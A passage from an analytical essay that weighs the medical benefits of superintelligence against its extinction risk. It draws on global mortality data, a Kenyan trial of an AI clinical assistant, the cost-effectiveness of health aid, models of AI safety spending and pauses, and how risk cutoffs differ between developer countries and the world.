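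Discounting removes most of this effect. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a guaranteed 1,400-year life starting in 20 years justifies accepting a 28% risk, and a 1% chance of that life justifies accepting only a 0.4% risk.

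## Where avertable deaths occur and whether AI medicine would prevent them

The case for speed assumes that most people AI medicine could save live in poorer countries and that the treatments would reach them.

### Total deaths, deaths per person and deaths at the same age

The table below uses UN-based figures from *All countries*, published by INED, the French demographic institute. The yearly numbers of deaths are calculated from its population figures, birth rates and death rates.

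| | People (millions) | Aged 65 or over | Deaths a year | Deaths per 1,000 people | Life expectancy at birth | Infant deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,585 | 3.8% | 11.9 million | 7.5 | 64.4 | 2.0 million |
| Asia | 4,863 | 10.5% | 35.0 million | 7.2 | 75.4 | 1.3 million |
| Europe | 743 | 21.4% | 8.5 million | 11.4 | 79.6 | 20,000 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 672 | 10.5% | 4.6 million | 6.8 | 76.2 | 110,000 |
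| Northern America | 390 | 19.0% | 3.5 million | 8.9 | 80.1 | 19,000 |
| World | 8,301 | 10.6% | 63.9 million | 7.7 | 73.8 | 3.4 million |

Asia has more than half of the world's deaths because it has more than half of the world's people. Africa has 19% of each. Europeans are more likely than Africans to die in any given year, even though they live 15 years longer on average, because many more of them are old. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) warns that if two countries have similar mortality at each age, the one with the older population will report more deaths per person.

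*Burden of disease in the Belt and Road countries* compares deaths by income group among the members of China's Belt and Road investment programme, where 42.8 million people died in 2021. Middle-income countries had the most deaths, and including India, which is not a member, would have raised their total further. Low-income countries had the highest death rate and high-income countries the lowest, when rates are calculated as if every country had the same mix of ages.

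Less than a tenth of the world's people live in countries that the World Bank classifies as low-income. India, Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh are all classified as lower-middle-income. The largest number of preventable deaths is therefore in middle-income countries, although the risk of death at any given age is highest in low-income ones.

DALYs, the years of healthy life lost to early death or illness, follow the same pattern in total and after adjusting for age. The world lost about 2.8 billion DALYs in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the Global Burden of Disease study. Noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer caused about 1.8 billion of these.

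DALYs per person differ from deaths per person because an early death takes many more years of life than a late one. The Global Burden of Disease study counts nearly 90 lost years when a newborn dies. On INED's figures, Africa loses about 113 years of life per 1,000 people each year to infant deaths alone, compared with about two in Europe. If the average European death takes 15 years of life, Europe loses about 170 years per 1,000 people each year to deaths at all ages. Africa loses more than that if its other deaths take more than about nine years each, and they take far more because few Africans are old.

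Estimates of what people die from are less certain than these totals. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, but its *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports meaningful cause-of-death information for only about 12 million of them. Researchers use statistical models to fill the gaps, which tend to be largest in poor countries. WHO officials told Scientific American that cuts to foreign health aid had disrupted the systems that collect health data.

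### Deaths in childhood and deaths in old age

Vaccines for infants and treatments for ageing would mostly save people in different places. Africa has 58% of the world's infant deaths but 7% of the world's people aged 65 or over. Asia has 58% of people in that age group, and Europe has 18%. A drug that slowed ageing would at first prevent relatively few deaths in Africa, even if every African could get it.

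Causes of death differ in the same way. According to ONE Data, the data service of an anti-poverty campaign, six of the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries in 2019 were preventable infectious diseases. Only one of the six, infections of the lungs and airways, was also among the top ten in richer groups of countries. Cancer is more common where people live longer. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that high-income countries had 7.8 million of the 18.5 million new cases in 2023, and low-income countries had 0.7 million.

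Deaths in early childhood are a small share of all deaths but a large share of the years lost. About 4.7 million children under five died in 2023, roughly one in 13 of all deaths. Yet IHME, the institute that coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study, estimated that newborn disorders caused the loss of 186 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in 2021, almost as many as the 188 million from ischaemic heart disease.

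This balance is shifting towards old age. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) reports that DALYs from infectious diseases such as HIV and diarrhoea fell by more than half after 2000, while those from diabetes and Alzheimer's disease more than doubled. In 1995, 17% of deaths worldwide were at age 80 or over. UN projections cited in Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) put that share above half by the late 2050s. If AI took several decades to produce treatments for ageing, more people in today's poor countries would by then be old enough to need them soon.

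Treating ageing alone would not give people in poor countries the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, because young people there face more dangers than those in rich countries. *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* reports 43.8 road deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 7.5 in high-income ones, after adjusting for age. Adding that difference to Bostrom's death rate shortens the 1,400 years to about 930, before counting infections or deaths in childbirth. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infections and accidents, but making roads safer would require more than medicine.

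### Whether people in poor countries have fewer years left

Bostrom claims that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger. He uses this claim to argue for launching AI earlier if people who are worse off should be given extra weight.

The next table tests this for four countries by combining approximate UN age structures for 2023 with remaining life expectancy at each age under current death rates. The averages could be wrong by a year or two.

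| | Life expectancy at birth | Median age | Average years left | Average expected age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 54 | 18 | 41 | 64 |
| Bangladesh | 75 | 26 | 48 | 78 |
| United States | 79 | 38 | 42 | 82 |
| Japan | 85 | 49 | 39 | 87 |

The claim does not hold for Bangladesh, where people have on average about six more years left to live than Americans and nine more than the Japanese. Nigeria has one of the lowest life expectancies in the world, but Nigerians have on average about as many years left as Americans and slightly more than the Japanese. The same method gives an average of about 47 years left for Africa as a whole and 39 for Europe.

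At any given age, the Japanese can expect to live much longer than Nigerians. Children under 15 have about 77 years left in Japan and 53 in Nigeria. But this age group makes up 41% of Nigeria's population and only 11% of Japan's, where 29% of people are 65 or over and have about 14 years left. If death rates keep falling, the advantage of countries with younger populations will probably be larger than the table shows, because their people will benefit from the improvements for longer.

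Bostrom's argument about the worse off does not depend entirely on this claim. On one view he discusses, how well off people are depends on the total length of their lives. Nigerians are still much worse off on that view, since they can expect to die at 64 on average, compared with 87 for the Japanese. He also argues that people whose lives are hard now have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a much better life.

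About 1.1% of Europeans die each year but only 0.75% of Africans, because Europeans are older on average. If a successful AI launch gave everyone still alive the same long life, delaying it by a year would therefore lose a larger share of those future years in Europe than in Africa.

### Deaths that existing treatments could prevent

How much a country gains also depends on its health reach, meaning how much of the benefit gets to its people. Many people still die for lack of treatments that have existed for decades. The tetanus vaccine is about a century old and very cheap, but *Global, regional, and national burden of tetanus in 204 countries and territories* estimates that the 2023 death rate from tetanus was more than 100 times as high worldwide as in high-income countries. The worldwide rate had fallen by 95% since 1990, which shows that better delivery of an old vaccine can greatly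 reduce deaths.

If infants in Africa died at the European rate, about 1.8 million fewer would die each year. Europe keeps its rate low with vaccines, antibiotics, skilled care at birth, clean water and good nutrition, none of which require a new discovery.

Kruk and colleagues (2018) made a broader estimate, covering 137 low- and middle-income countries. They attributed 8.6 million deaths in 2016 to a lack of good health care, about 15% of all deaths worldwide that year. Some of those people would have needed surgery or other expensive care, so a cheap pill or vaccine would not have saved all of them. About 3.6 million had not used health care for their condition, and the other 5 million had received poor care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that clinics need to improve their care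 as well as treat more people.

New medicines have often taken years to reach poor countries. Combination drug treatment for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, roughly 2% of those who needed it. Price was a major obstacle at first. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 until an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350 in 2001. As treatment spread, deaths from AIDS fell from more than 5,000 a day in 2004 to 1,726, according to ONE Data.

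The delay was longer for the pneumococcal conjugate vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. The United States licensed it in 2000. In 2009, Rwanda became the first low-income country to offer it nationwide, and India began introducing it only in 2017.

Delays can be much shorter when funders commit money in advance. The United States approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, in June 2025. Eswatini and Zambia received their first small shipments that November, because international funders had already agreed to pay for doses. But most people who could benefit must wait longer.

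Some diseases of the poor still lack good treatments, so delivery is not the only problem. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but less than 1% of research spending. That 12% would be about 340 million DALYs, nearly twice the burden of ischaemic heart disease, so it probably includes major infections such as malaria and tuberculosis, which are not usually classed as neglected tropical diseases. AI could make research on these diseases cheaper and faster, but Rethink Priorities expects companies to keep using it mainly for diseases with profitable markets unless governments or charities pay them to do otherwise.

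### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

AI could also improve the care that clinics provide with existing treatments. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check a clinical officer's notes during the visit and suggest corrections.

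*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), the first large study, covered nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinical officers with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All the clinical officers who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care. OpenAI took part in the study.

Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether patients were healthier as a result. In a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, they gave AI Consult to 52 clinical officers and had another 51 work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and asked experts to judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

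Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But the clinics contributed unequal numbers to the two groups. For example, one had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

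The two Penda studies had different results, as Okumu (2026) points out in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, but the results are compatible because most patients at these clinics recover even when the clinical officer makes a mistake. If mistakes caused every treatment failure and the tool prevented 15% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial could not rule out an effect of that size. Detecting such an effect reliably would take more than 60,000 patients.

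The trial recorded deaths but was far too small to show whether the tool prevented any. Across both groups, six patients died and 27 went to hospital. The researchers had excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, which left out many of the patients most likely to die. They calculated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial. Detecting a 17% reduction in deaths alone, the size of the effect in the Taiwanese hospital trial, would take about 1.6 million patients like those at Penda.

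The documented quality of care did improve. Independent reviewers of 2,000 visits more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had used AI Consult. A panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Yet the clinical officers fully followed the advice in a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28% of cases, so the tool might have done more good if they had trusted it more.

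### Whether AI can make up for a shortage of health workers

Optimists point out that trained staff are scarce and AI advice is cheap. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With about 1.3 billion people, the region would need more than four million extra doctors to close the gap. The language model in the Penda trial cost four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. At that price, advice for a billion visits would cost $40 million, though this excludes computers, internet connections and support staff.

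AI advice targets the larger part of the problem that Kruk and colleagues identified, the 5 million deaths a year after poor care. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13%. If such tools reduced those deaths by the same percentage, they would prevent about 650,000 deaths a year, or about 1% of all deaths worldwide. However, no trial has shown that deaths would fall in proportion to errors.

The tool could also have benefits that would not show up in a 14-day trial. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication. The consequences of missing such a defect might not appear for months or years.

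Newer models may also give better advice. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test of medical ability, doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. The company argues that the main obstacle is now the gap between what models can do and how clinics use them.

Sceptics doubt that a lack of advice is the main problem in most clinics. New diagnostic tools still depend on trained workers, supply chains and digital infrastructure, and Rethink Priorities thinks AI is unlikely to replace these fully. It expects AI to help most where the problem is missing information. WHO has warned that underinvestment in primary care, shortages of skilled staff, and gaps in immunisation and safe childbirth services are holding countries back (UN News, 2025).

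Better diagnosis does not help patients who then go untreated. In the Penda trial, clinical officers in the two groups diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 adults for the first time, but only 59 of these patients started treatment, even though the drugs are old and cheap. The proportion starting treatment was no higher with the AI tool.

Penda's clinics are also unusual in having electronic records and regular audits, and all of those in the trial were in or near Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards, because their staff make more mistakes. But many of those clinics lack the computers and reliable internet the tool needs. The tool also cannot help people who never see a clinical officer, and in Kruk's estimate about 40% of those who died never saw one. Advice by mobile phone might help some of them, if they could get the treatment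 it recommended.

A superintelligence might overcome some of these limits, for example by designing treatments that need no refrigeration or specialist staff, or by making poor countries rich enough to build better health systems. How quickly this happened would depend partly on who controlled the AI and who paid for the treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AGI development might benefit more than people elsewhere, but he doesn't examine that question in his paper.

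## Safer ways to obtain the same health gains

Jones and Bostrom compare successful AI with a world in which death rates stay as they are, so they credit AI with the whole fall in mortality. Specialised medical AI or ordinary health spending might achieve some of that fall without an extinction risk. Developers might also be able to make the AI safer before launching it.

### How a better alternative lowers the cutoff

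Each cutoff compares AI with one alternative. It equals one minus the ratio of welfare under that alternative to welfare with successful AI, so a better alternative lowers the cutoff.

In Jones's model with γ at 2, successful AI brings 10% growth, halves mortality and produces welfare of 458. Each row of the table compares that outcome with a different alternative without AI, always with 2% growth. Only the first row is Jones's own result, and the rest apply his formula.

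| Fall in mortality available without AI | Welfare under the alternative | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 325 | 29.0% |
| Half of it, at once | 373 | 18.5% |
| All of it, after 50 years | 367 | 19.8% |
| All of it, after 20 years | 402 | 12.3% |
| All of it, after 10 years | 418 | 8.7% |
| All of it, at once | 438 | 4.3% |

If a safer alternative delivered all the same health gains immediately, faster growth would be the only remaining reason to accept AI's extinction risk, and the cutoff for an acceptable risk would drop to 4.3%. Even an alternative that took 20 years to deliver the same medicine would more than halve the cutoff. If the alternative carried a small extinction risk of its own, the cutoff would rise by about the same amount, so a 1% risk would raise it from 4.3% to 5.3%.

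These reductions are large because the AI in Jones's model only doubles life expectancy. If AI would give people 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, an alternative that raised their remaining years from 40 to 60 would lower the cutoff only from 97.1% to 95.7%. The alternative would have to give them 700 years to lower the cutoff to 50%. Better ordinary medicine can therefore replace the modest benefits that people expect from AI, but not rejuvenation.

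### Specialised AI for medicine

Some people suggest building AI that is very good at medical research and little else. On the last of his August 2025 lecture slides, Jones asks whether focusing on "narrow A.I.", such as AI for medical research, might be an effective way to reduce extinction risk. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a fuller case in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would stop companies from building those systems and encourage them to build powerful tools instead.

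A program that predicts protein shapes doesn't make plans, so it can't pursue the wrong ones. The AI-designed drugs now in late trials came from roughly this kind of software.

Specialised AI might improve health more slowly than a superintelligence would. Clinical trials would probably delay drugs from either one, but Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade depends on AI that can do a scientist's whole job, including choosing which hypotheses to test. A system with such general abilities might no longer count as specialised. Specialised AI therefore looks most promising for diseases that researchers already understand fairly well, and least certain for ageing.

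Bostrom warns that specialised AI could also be dangerous because it could spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. But a government could restrict access to a biological design tool, and even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors. Developers would probably also create the same dangerous abilities on the way to superintelligence. Bostrom replies that a long pause would leave the world exposed to those abilities for longer, without the more advanced AI that could help defend against them.

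He agrees that a medical breakthrough from another source would change the best launch date. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch while facing a risk of death equivalent to less than ten years at present rates (five years at the present rate plus 45 at a tenth of it, or 9.5 years). The breakthrough could change the best date before it arrived, because people who foresaw it would already expect to live longer without AGI.

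We can estimate the size of this effect with the undiscounted timing formula from earlier. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the yearly death rate before launch falls from one in 40 to one in 400. The risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile then drops from 18.6% to 1.7%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to about 24 years.

Bostrom finds a much smaller effect in his more elaborate model. He supposes that mortality falls to its post-AI level as soon as AGI is available, before anyone launches it. With a 3% discount rate, the best pauses become only moderately longer. Safety improves fastest at the start of a pause, so there is less to gain from a long one, and impatience now matters more than mortality. With a 1.5% discount rate, the pauses are longer, especially if the AI is still very dangerous after the early progress.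 Even if nobody died of ordinary causes, people might eventually want to launch because they expected life to be better afterwards.

### Health spending in poor countries

Money could prevent many deaths without any new technology. In *Our Top Charities* (updated September 2025), the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates these average costs per life saved by its grants for 2022–2024.

| Programme | Approximate unit cost | Cost per life saved |
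|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life with vitamin A supplements costs an estimated $3,500, far more than a single supplement, because most of the children who receive one would have survived without it. The estimates are uncertain, and GiveWell (2017) says it also considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. But the true cost would have to be well over a thousand times higher than estimated to approach the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life.

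GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* puts deaths under five in low-income and lower-middle-income countries at 4.33 million in 2024. It also calculates that poorer countries would have 87.5% fewer child deaths if their death rates matched those of rich countries. That would be about 3.8 million fewer deaths a year at the 2024 level. Saving those children at $5,500 each would cost about $21 billion a year. The true cost would be much higher, because cheap programmes alone would not bring death rates down that far. Even at ten times the price, it would be about $210 billion a year, or roughly two thirds of 1% of American GDP.

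Preventing those deaths would add roughly two years to life expectancy at birth worldwide, assuming that each child saved lives about 65 more years and that about 130 million children are born each year. In the earlier life table, curing a disease as deadly as cancer added less than three years for a 40-year-old. Aid therefore compares well with the kind of medical progress AI has begun to contribute to, but it can't come close to doubling lifespans. Its benefits would also go mainly to the countries for whose sake a global planner might want faster AI.

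Governments have recently been moving in the other direction. In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its main aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes. In *The Lancet* that year, Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues estimated how death rates in 133 countries and territories varied with the amount of USAID money each received from 2001 to 2021, after adjusting for other differences such as income and health care. They then simulated deaths up to 2030 with and without the cuts, and projected that the cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths, including 4.5 million among children under five. The uncertainty range for the total was 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

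That range doesn't cover every source of error. Countries that received more aid may have improved for reasons the researchers couldn't measure, in which case the estimate overstates aid's effect. The projection also assumes that nobody replaces the lost money, but it leaves out cuts by other donors. The total is therefore much less certain than the narrower finding that particular programmes save lives cheaply.

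Private donors have replaced only a small part of the lost aid. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in response to the cuts. It expects all the programmes it funded in its 2025 reporting year to save about 86,000 lives, equal to about 2% of yearly deaths of children under five in the countries above.

### Spending money and time on safer AI

Specialised AI and health aid would provide some of superintelligence's medical benefits without superintelligence. Safety research would keep all the benefits and lower the risk, so it matters even when the risk is already below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 29%, a planner would rather launch at a 20% risk than never launch. The expected value of launching at that risk is 366 in Jones's units. If safety research could lower the risk to 15%, the value would rise to 389. Spending a tenth of one year's consumption on the research would reduce welfare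 by only about 0.1.

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. People spend money on safety for T years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If N people each spend x, the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α is how effectively the money removes it. In the baseline case, T is ten years, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. The calculation counts only people who are already alive.

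Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Stanford GSB that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

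However, Jones's optimal spending shares look too high given his assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the rest of a person's life, as of ten years from now, at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The discrepancy seems to arise because his equations count the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero. In a rough recalculation of his simulations, optimal spending is positive in about 15% of them, instead of 67%.

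Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. With the full cost included and the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median estimate from AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

Spending one percent of GDP on AI safety would cost about $860 per American per year, or $8,600 over ten years. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the spending is worthwhile as long as it lowers everyone's chance of being killed by AI by at least 0.086 percentage points, for example from 5% to just over 4.9%. Jones assumes how effective safety spending is rather than estimating it from data, so the model can't show whether $310 billion a year would achieve that reduction.

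Safety work also takes time. In a 2024 extension of Jones's model, Houlden considers what happens if society can pause before running a dangerous AI. In the simple version of the model, where Houlden starts, AI speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction for as long as it runs. Jones had assumed no growth once the AI was off, but Houlden first allows the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI. With this change, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the AI is no longer worth switching on. A better alternative makes people less willing to take risks for growth, just as it does for health.

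He then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. In most of his cases the pause reduces welfare slightly, because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and even then only if the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In the best case the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

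In a last exercise, the planner chooses the length of the pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Houlden originally found that no pause was worthwhile in many cases. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his code miss the best answer, and that after the correction a pause is worthwhile in some of those cases. His original results are therefore poor evidence against pausing. His model also leaves out longer lives, so a pause in it delays economic growth but deprives nobody of a cure. He points out that waiting is unlikely to make AI safer unless somebody invests in safety research at the same time.

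### What is possible and what governments will do

A supporter of faster AI could accept all of this and still argue for the higher cutoff. Mosquito nets have been cheap for decades, yet governments have left many children without them. A government that has just cut its aid budget may still allow companies to build superintelligence. If nobody pays for the safer route, the people it could have saved will die unless AI saves them.

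Whether this argument works depends on what the planner controls. An ideal planner who can choose every policy would fund cheap health programmes, specialised medical AI and worthwhile safety research before taking a large risk with superintelligence. This planner would count only the benefits of superintelligence that the safer policies can't provide. If those policies could provide the whole fall in mortality in Jones's model, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would be 4.3%.

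A constrained planner, such as an AI regulator with no say over foreign aid, decides only whether AI goes ahead and has to predict what everyone else will do. The regulator should use the 29% cutoff if there is no chance that anyone will take the safer route, and otherwise should average over the possibilities. A one-in-ten chance that the safer route would deliver the whole fall in mortality at once lowers the cutoff to 26.6%, and an even chance lowers it to 16.7%.

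A national government is harder to classify, because it controls both its aid budget and its AI policy. In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never finish the review if he agreed to write it. Possibilists think he should agree, because he could write the review, while actualists think he should decline, because he wouldn't. On the possibilist view, a government can't justify gambling on AI by citing deaths it could cheaply prevent. On the actualist view it can, although it is still to blame for not preventing them.

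An actualist who assumes that governments won't spend $5,000 to save a child with existing medicine also needs a reason to expect them to pay for AI-designed medicine after a successful launch. Cheap new treatments might spread more easily than old ones, and AI might make countries rich enough to pay for their own. But governments may still fail to deliver the treatments, and that would lower the cutoff. If there is no safer route and only half of the AI-enabled fall in mortality reaches people, the cutoff in Jones's model drops from 29% to 17%. If none of it reaches them, the cutoff is 4.9%, the figure for faster growth alone.

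## When a global planner would accept more risk than a developer country

The sixth premise is that developer countries leave foreign lives out of their decisions about AI. If so, they ignore the people abroad whom AI medicine could save, and according to the argument they will therefore develop AI too slowly. But they also ignore the people abroad whom an AI catastrophe would kill, which could lead them to develop it too fast. Whether they move too slowly or too fast depends on how much people abroad would gain and how much danger extra speed adds.

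### The global cutoff as a weighted average

Jones calculates the cutoff for a single population, but his formula extends easily to several. A country whose welfare is A without AI and B with successful AI has a cutoff of 1 − A/B. Multiplying this by B gives B − A, the country's gain from success. The global cutoff is the sum of all these gains divided by the sum of all the Bs, which means that

global cutoff = sum over countries of (share of world welfare if AI succeeds × national cutoff)

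The global cutoff therefore lies between the lowest and highest national cutoffs. It exceeds the developer country's cutoff only if people elsewhere would gain proportionally more than its own people would.

Suppose the developer country has 1 billion people, 7 billion live elsewhere, and both groups have an average of 40 years left to live. Successful AI would raise that average to 50 years in the developer country and 60 elsewhere. The world's population would then have a total of 470 billion years left, compared with 320 billion without AI, so the global cutoff is 1 − 320/470, or 31.9%. The developer country's own cutoff is 20%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

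| | Developer country's cutoff | Cutoff for everyone else | Global cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else goes from 40 years to 60 | 20% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| Poor health reach leaves everyone else with 44 years | 20% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| As in the top row, but the developer country also takes profit and power from the others | 33.3% | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Developer country gets 1,400 years, everyone else 930 | 97.1% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

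The top row shows the case that supporters of the argument have in mind. The global cutoff stays above the developer country's only if people abroad get at least 60% of the possible fall in mortality. In the second row they get only 27%, so the planner would accept less risk than the developer country.

In the third row, the winner of the AI race gains profit and power that its residents value as much as ten more years of life each, and people elsewhere lose the same total amount. This transfer doesn't change the world's total, so the global cutoff stays at 31.9%. But the developer country now accepts a risk of up to 33.3%, more than the planner would, even though AI still greatly improves health abroad.

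In the bottom row, people in the developer country live 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, and people elsewhere live 930 years because their roads are more dangerous. Very large medical gains push every national cutoff close to 100%, so the planner's cutoff hardly differs from the developer country's. Health gains therefore support a higher global cutoff only if they are moderate in size, larger abroad than at home, and widely delivered.

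All four rows use 40 years of remaining life for everyone, but Bangladeshis have about 48 and Americans about 42. If AI gave both 20 more years, the American cutoff would be 32% and the Bangladeshi one 29%, because 20 years adds proportionally less to a longer remaining life.

### Lives valued by national income

If a global planner valued each life at its own country's value of a statistical life, much of the difference between the planner's cutoff and the developer country's would disappear, whichever of them was more cautious. Suppose people in the developer country are ten times as rich as everyone else, and the value of a life rises in proportion to income. Each year of life there then counts ten times as much. The global cutoff falls from 31.9% to 26.1% in the top row of the table and rises from 10.6% to 15.8% in the second.

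Income also affects how much people have to gain. With γ at 2, a year of life at one fifth of average American consumption is worth 2 in Jones's model, compared with 6 at the American average and 7 with limitless consumption. Leaving aside health and the growth that would happen anyway, the poorer person would accept a 71% risk of death for limitless consumption, while the average American would accept 14%. This difference is much larger than any in the table above. However, the same formula gives a year of life a negative value below about $5,700 of consumption, implying that a great many people alive today would be better off dead. Jones fitted the formula to American figures, and it is a poor guide to what much poorer people would risk.

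### Priority for the worse off

Many people think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom takes this as a reason to launch superintelligence earlier, since the worse off have less to lose and more to gain. In the 1-billion and 7-billion example, counting each year of life outside the developer country twice raises the global cutoff from 31.9% to 32.6%. But if AI's health benefits reach other countries poorly, the same weighting lowers the cutoff from 10.6% to 9.9%. The extra weight moves the global cutoff toward the cutoff for people outside the developer country, which is high only if AI would help them a lot.

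The result also depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, old people get more weight and the launch should come sooner. If they are those whose whole lives will be shortest, Bostrom says the old still get more weight in rich countries, because younger people there can expect decades of further medical progress. He leaves the question open for poor countries, where high infant mortality complicates it. He also considers the view that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. On that view the launch should come much later, because only the young could still lose part of their 70 years. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem unattractive at 80 mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which successful AI might remove.

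These versions of priority all rank people by how their lives would go without AI. A planner could instead give priority to people whose lives turn out badly. This can favor caution, because a catastrophe would make nearly everyone badly off. Take a 30-year-old who would die at 70 without AI, at 90 with successful AI and at 30 in a catastrophe. If only the number of years matters, the cutoff is 33%. If the planner values a life by the square root of its length, which gives more weight to preventing short lives, the cutoff falls to 28%.

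### How much risk a year's speed is worth

A country might set the right cutoff and still develop AI at the wrong pace. Suppose that launching a year sooner would prevent 8 million deaths among the 8 billion people outside the developer country, and that each person saved would live another 50 years, for a total gain of 400 million years of life. If those 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, each percentage point of extra extinction risk reduces their expected years of life by 3.2 billion. Launching a year sooner therefore justifies at most 0.125 percentage points of added risk. If successful AI would lengthen the lives that a catastrophe would end, so that each person stood to lose 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 0.083 points.

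Eight million lives saved is a generous figure, about one in eight of the world's yearly deaths and close to the 8.6 million that Kruk and colleagues attributed to a lack of good health care in poorer countries. For the people saved to gain 50 years each, most would have to be children or young adults.

The added risk could easily be larger than 0.125 points. If a year of safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk, as in Bostrom's scenarios, launching a year early when the risk is 20% adds one or two points. One point is 80 million expected deaths abroad, ten times as many as the extra speed would prevent. At those rates, people abroad would benefit from the speed only if the risk had already fallen to about 2.5% or 1.25%, respectively.

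A country that ignores foreigners considers only how much its own residents value faster AI development. An added risk of 0.125 points would shorten each resident's expected life by about 18 days, a loss worth $12,500 at Jones's American value of $250,000 per year of life. If residents value having AI a year sooner at more than that, their government will accept more added risk than the benefits abroad would justify. The global planner would then want a slower pace than the country, because the planner's limit averages the limits for people at home and abroad.

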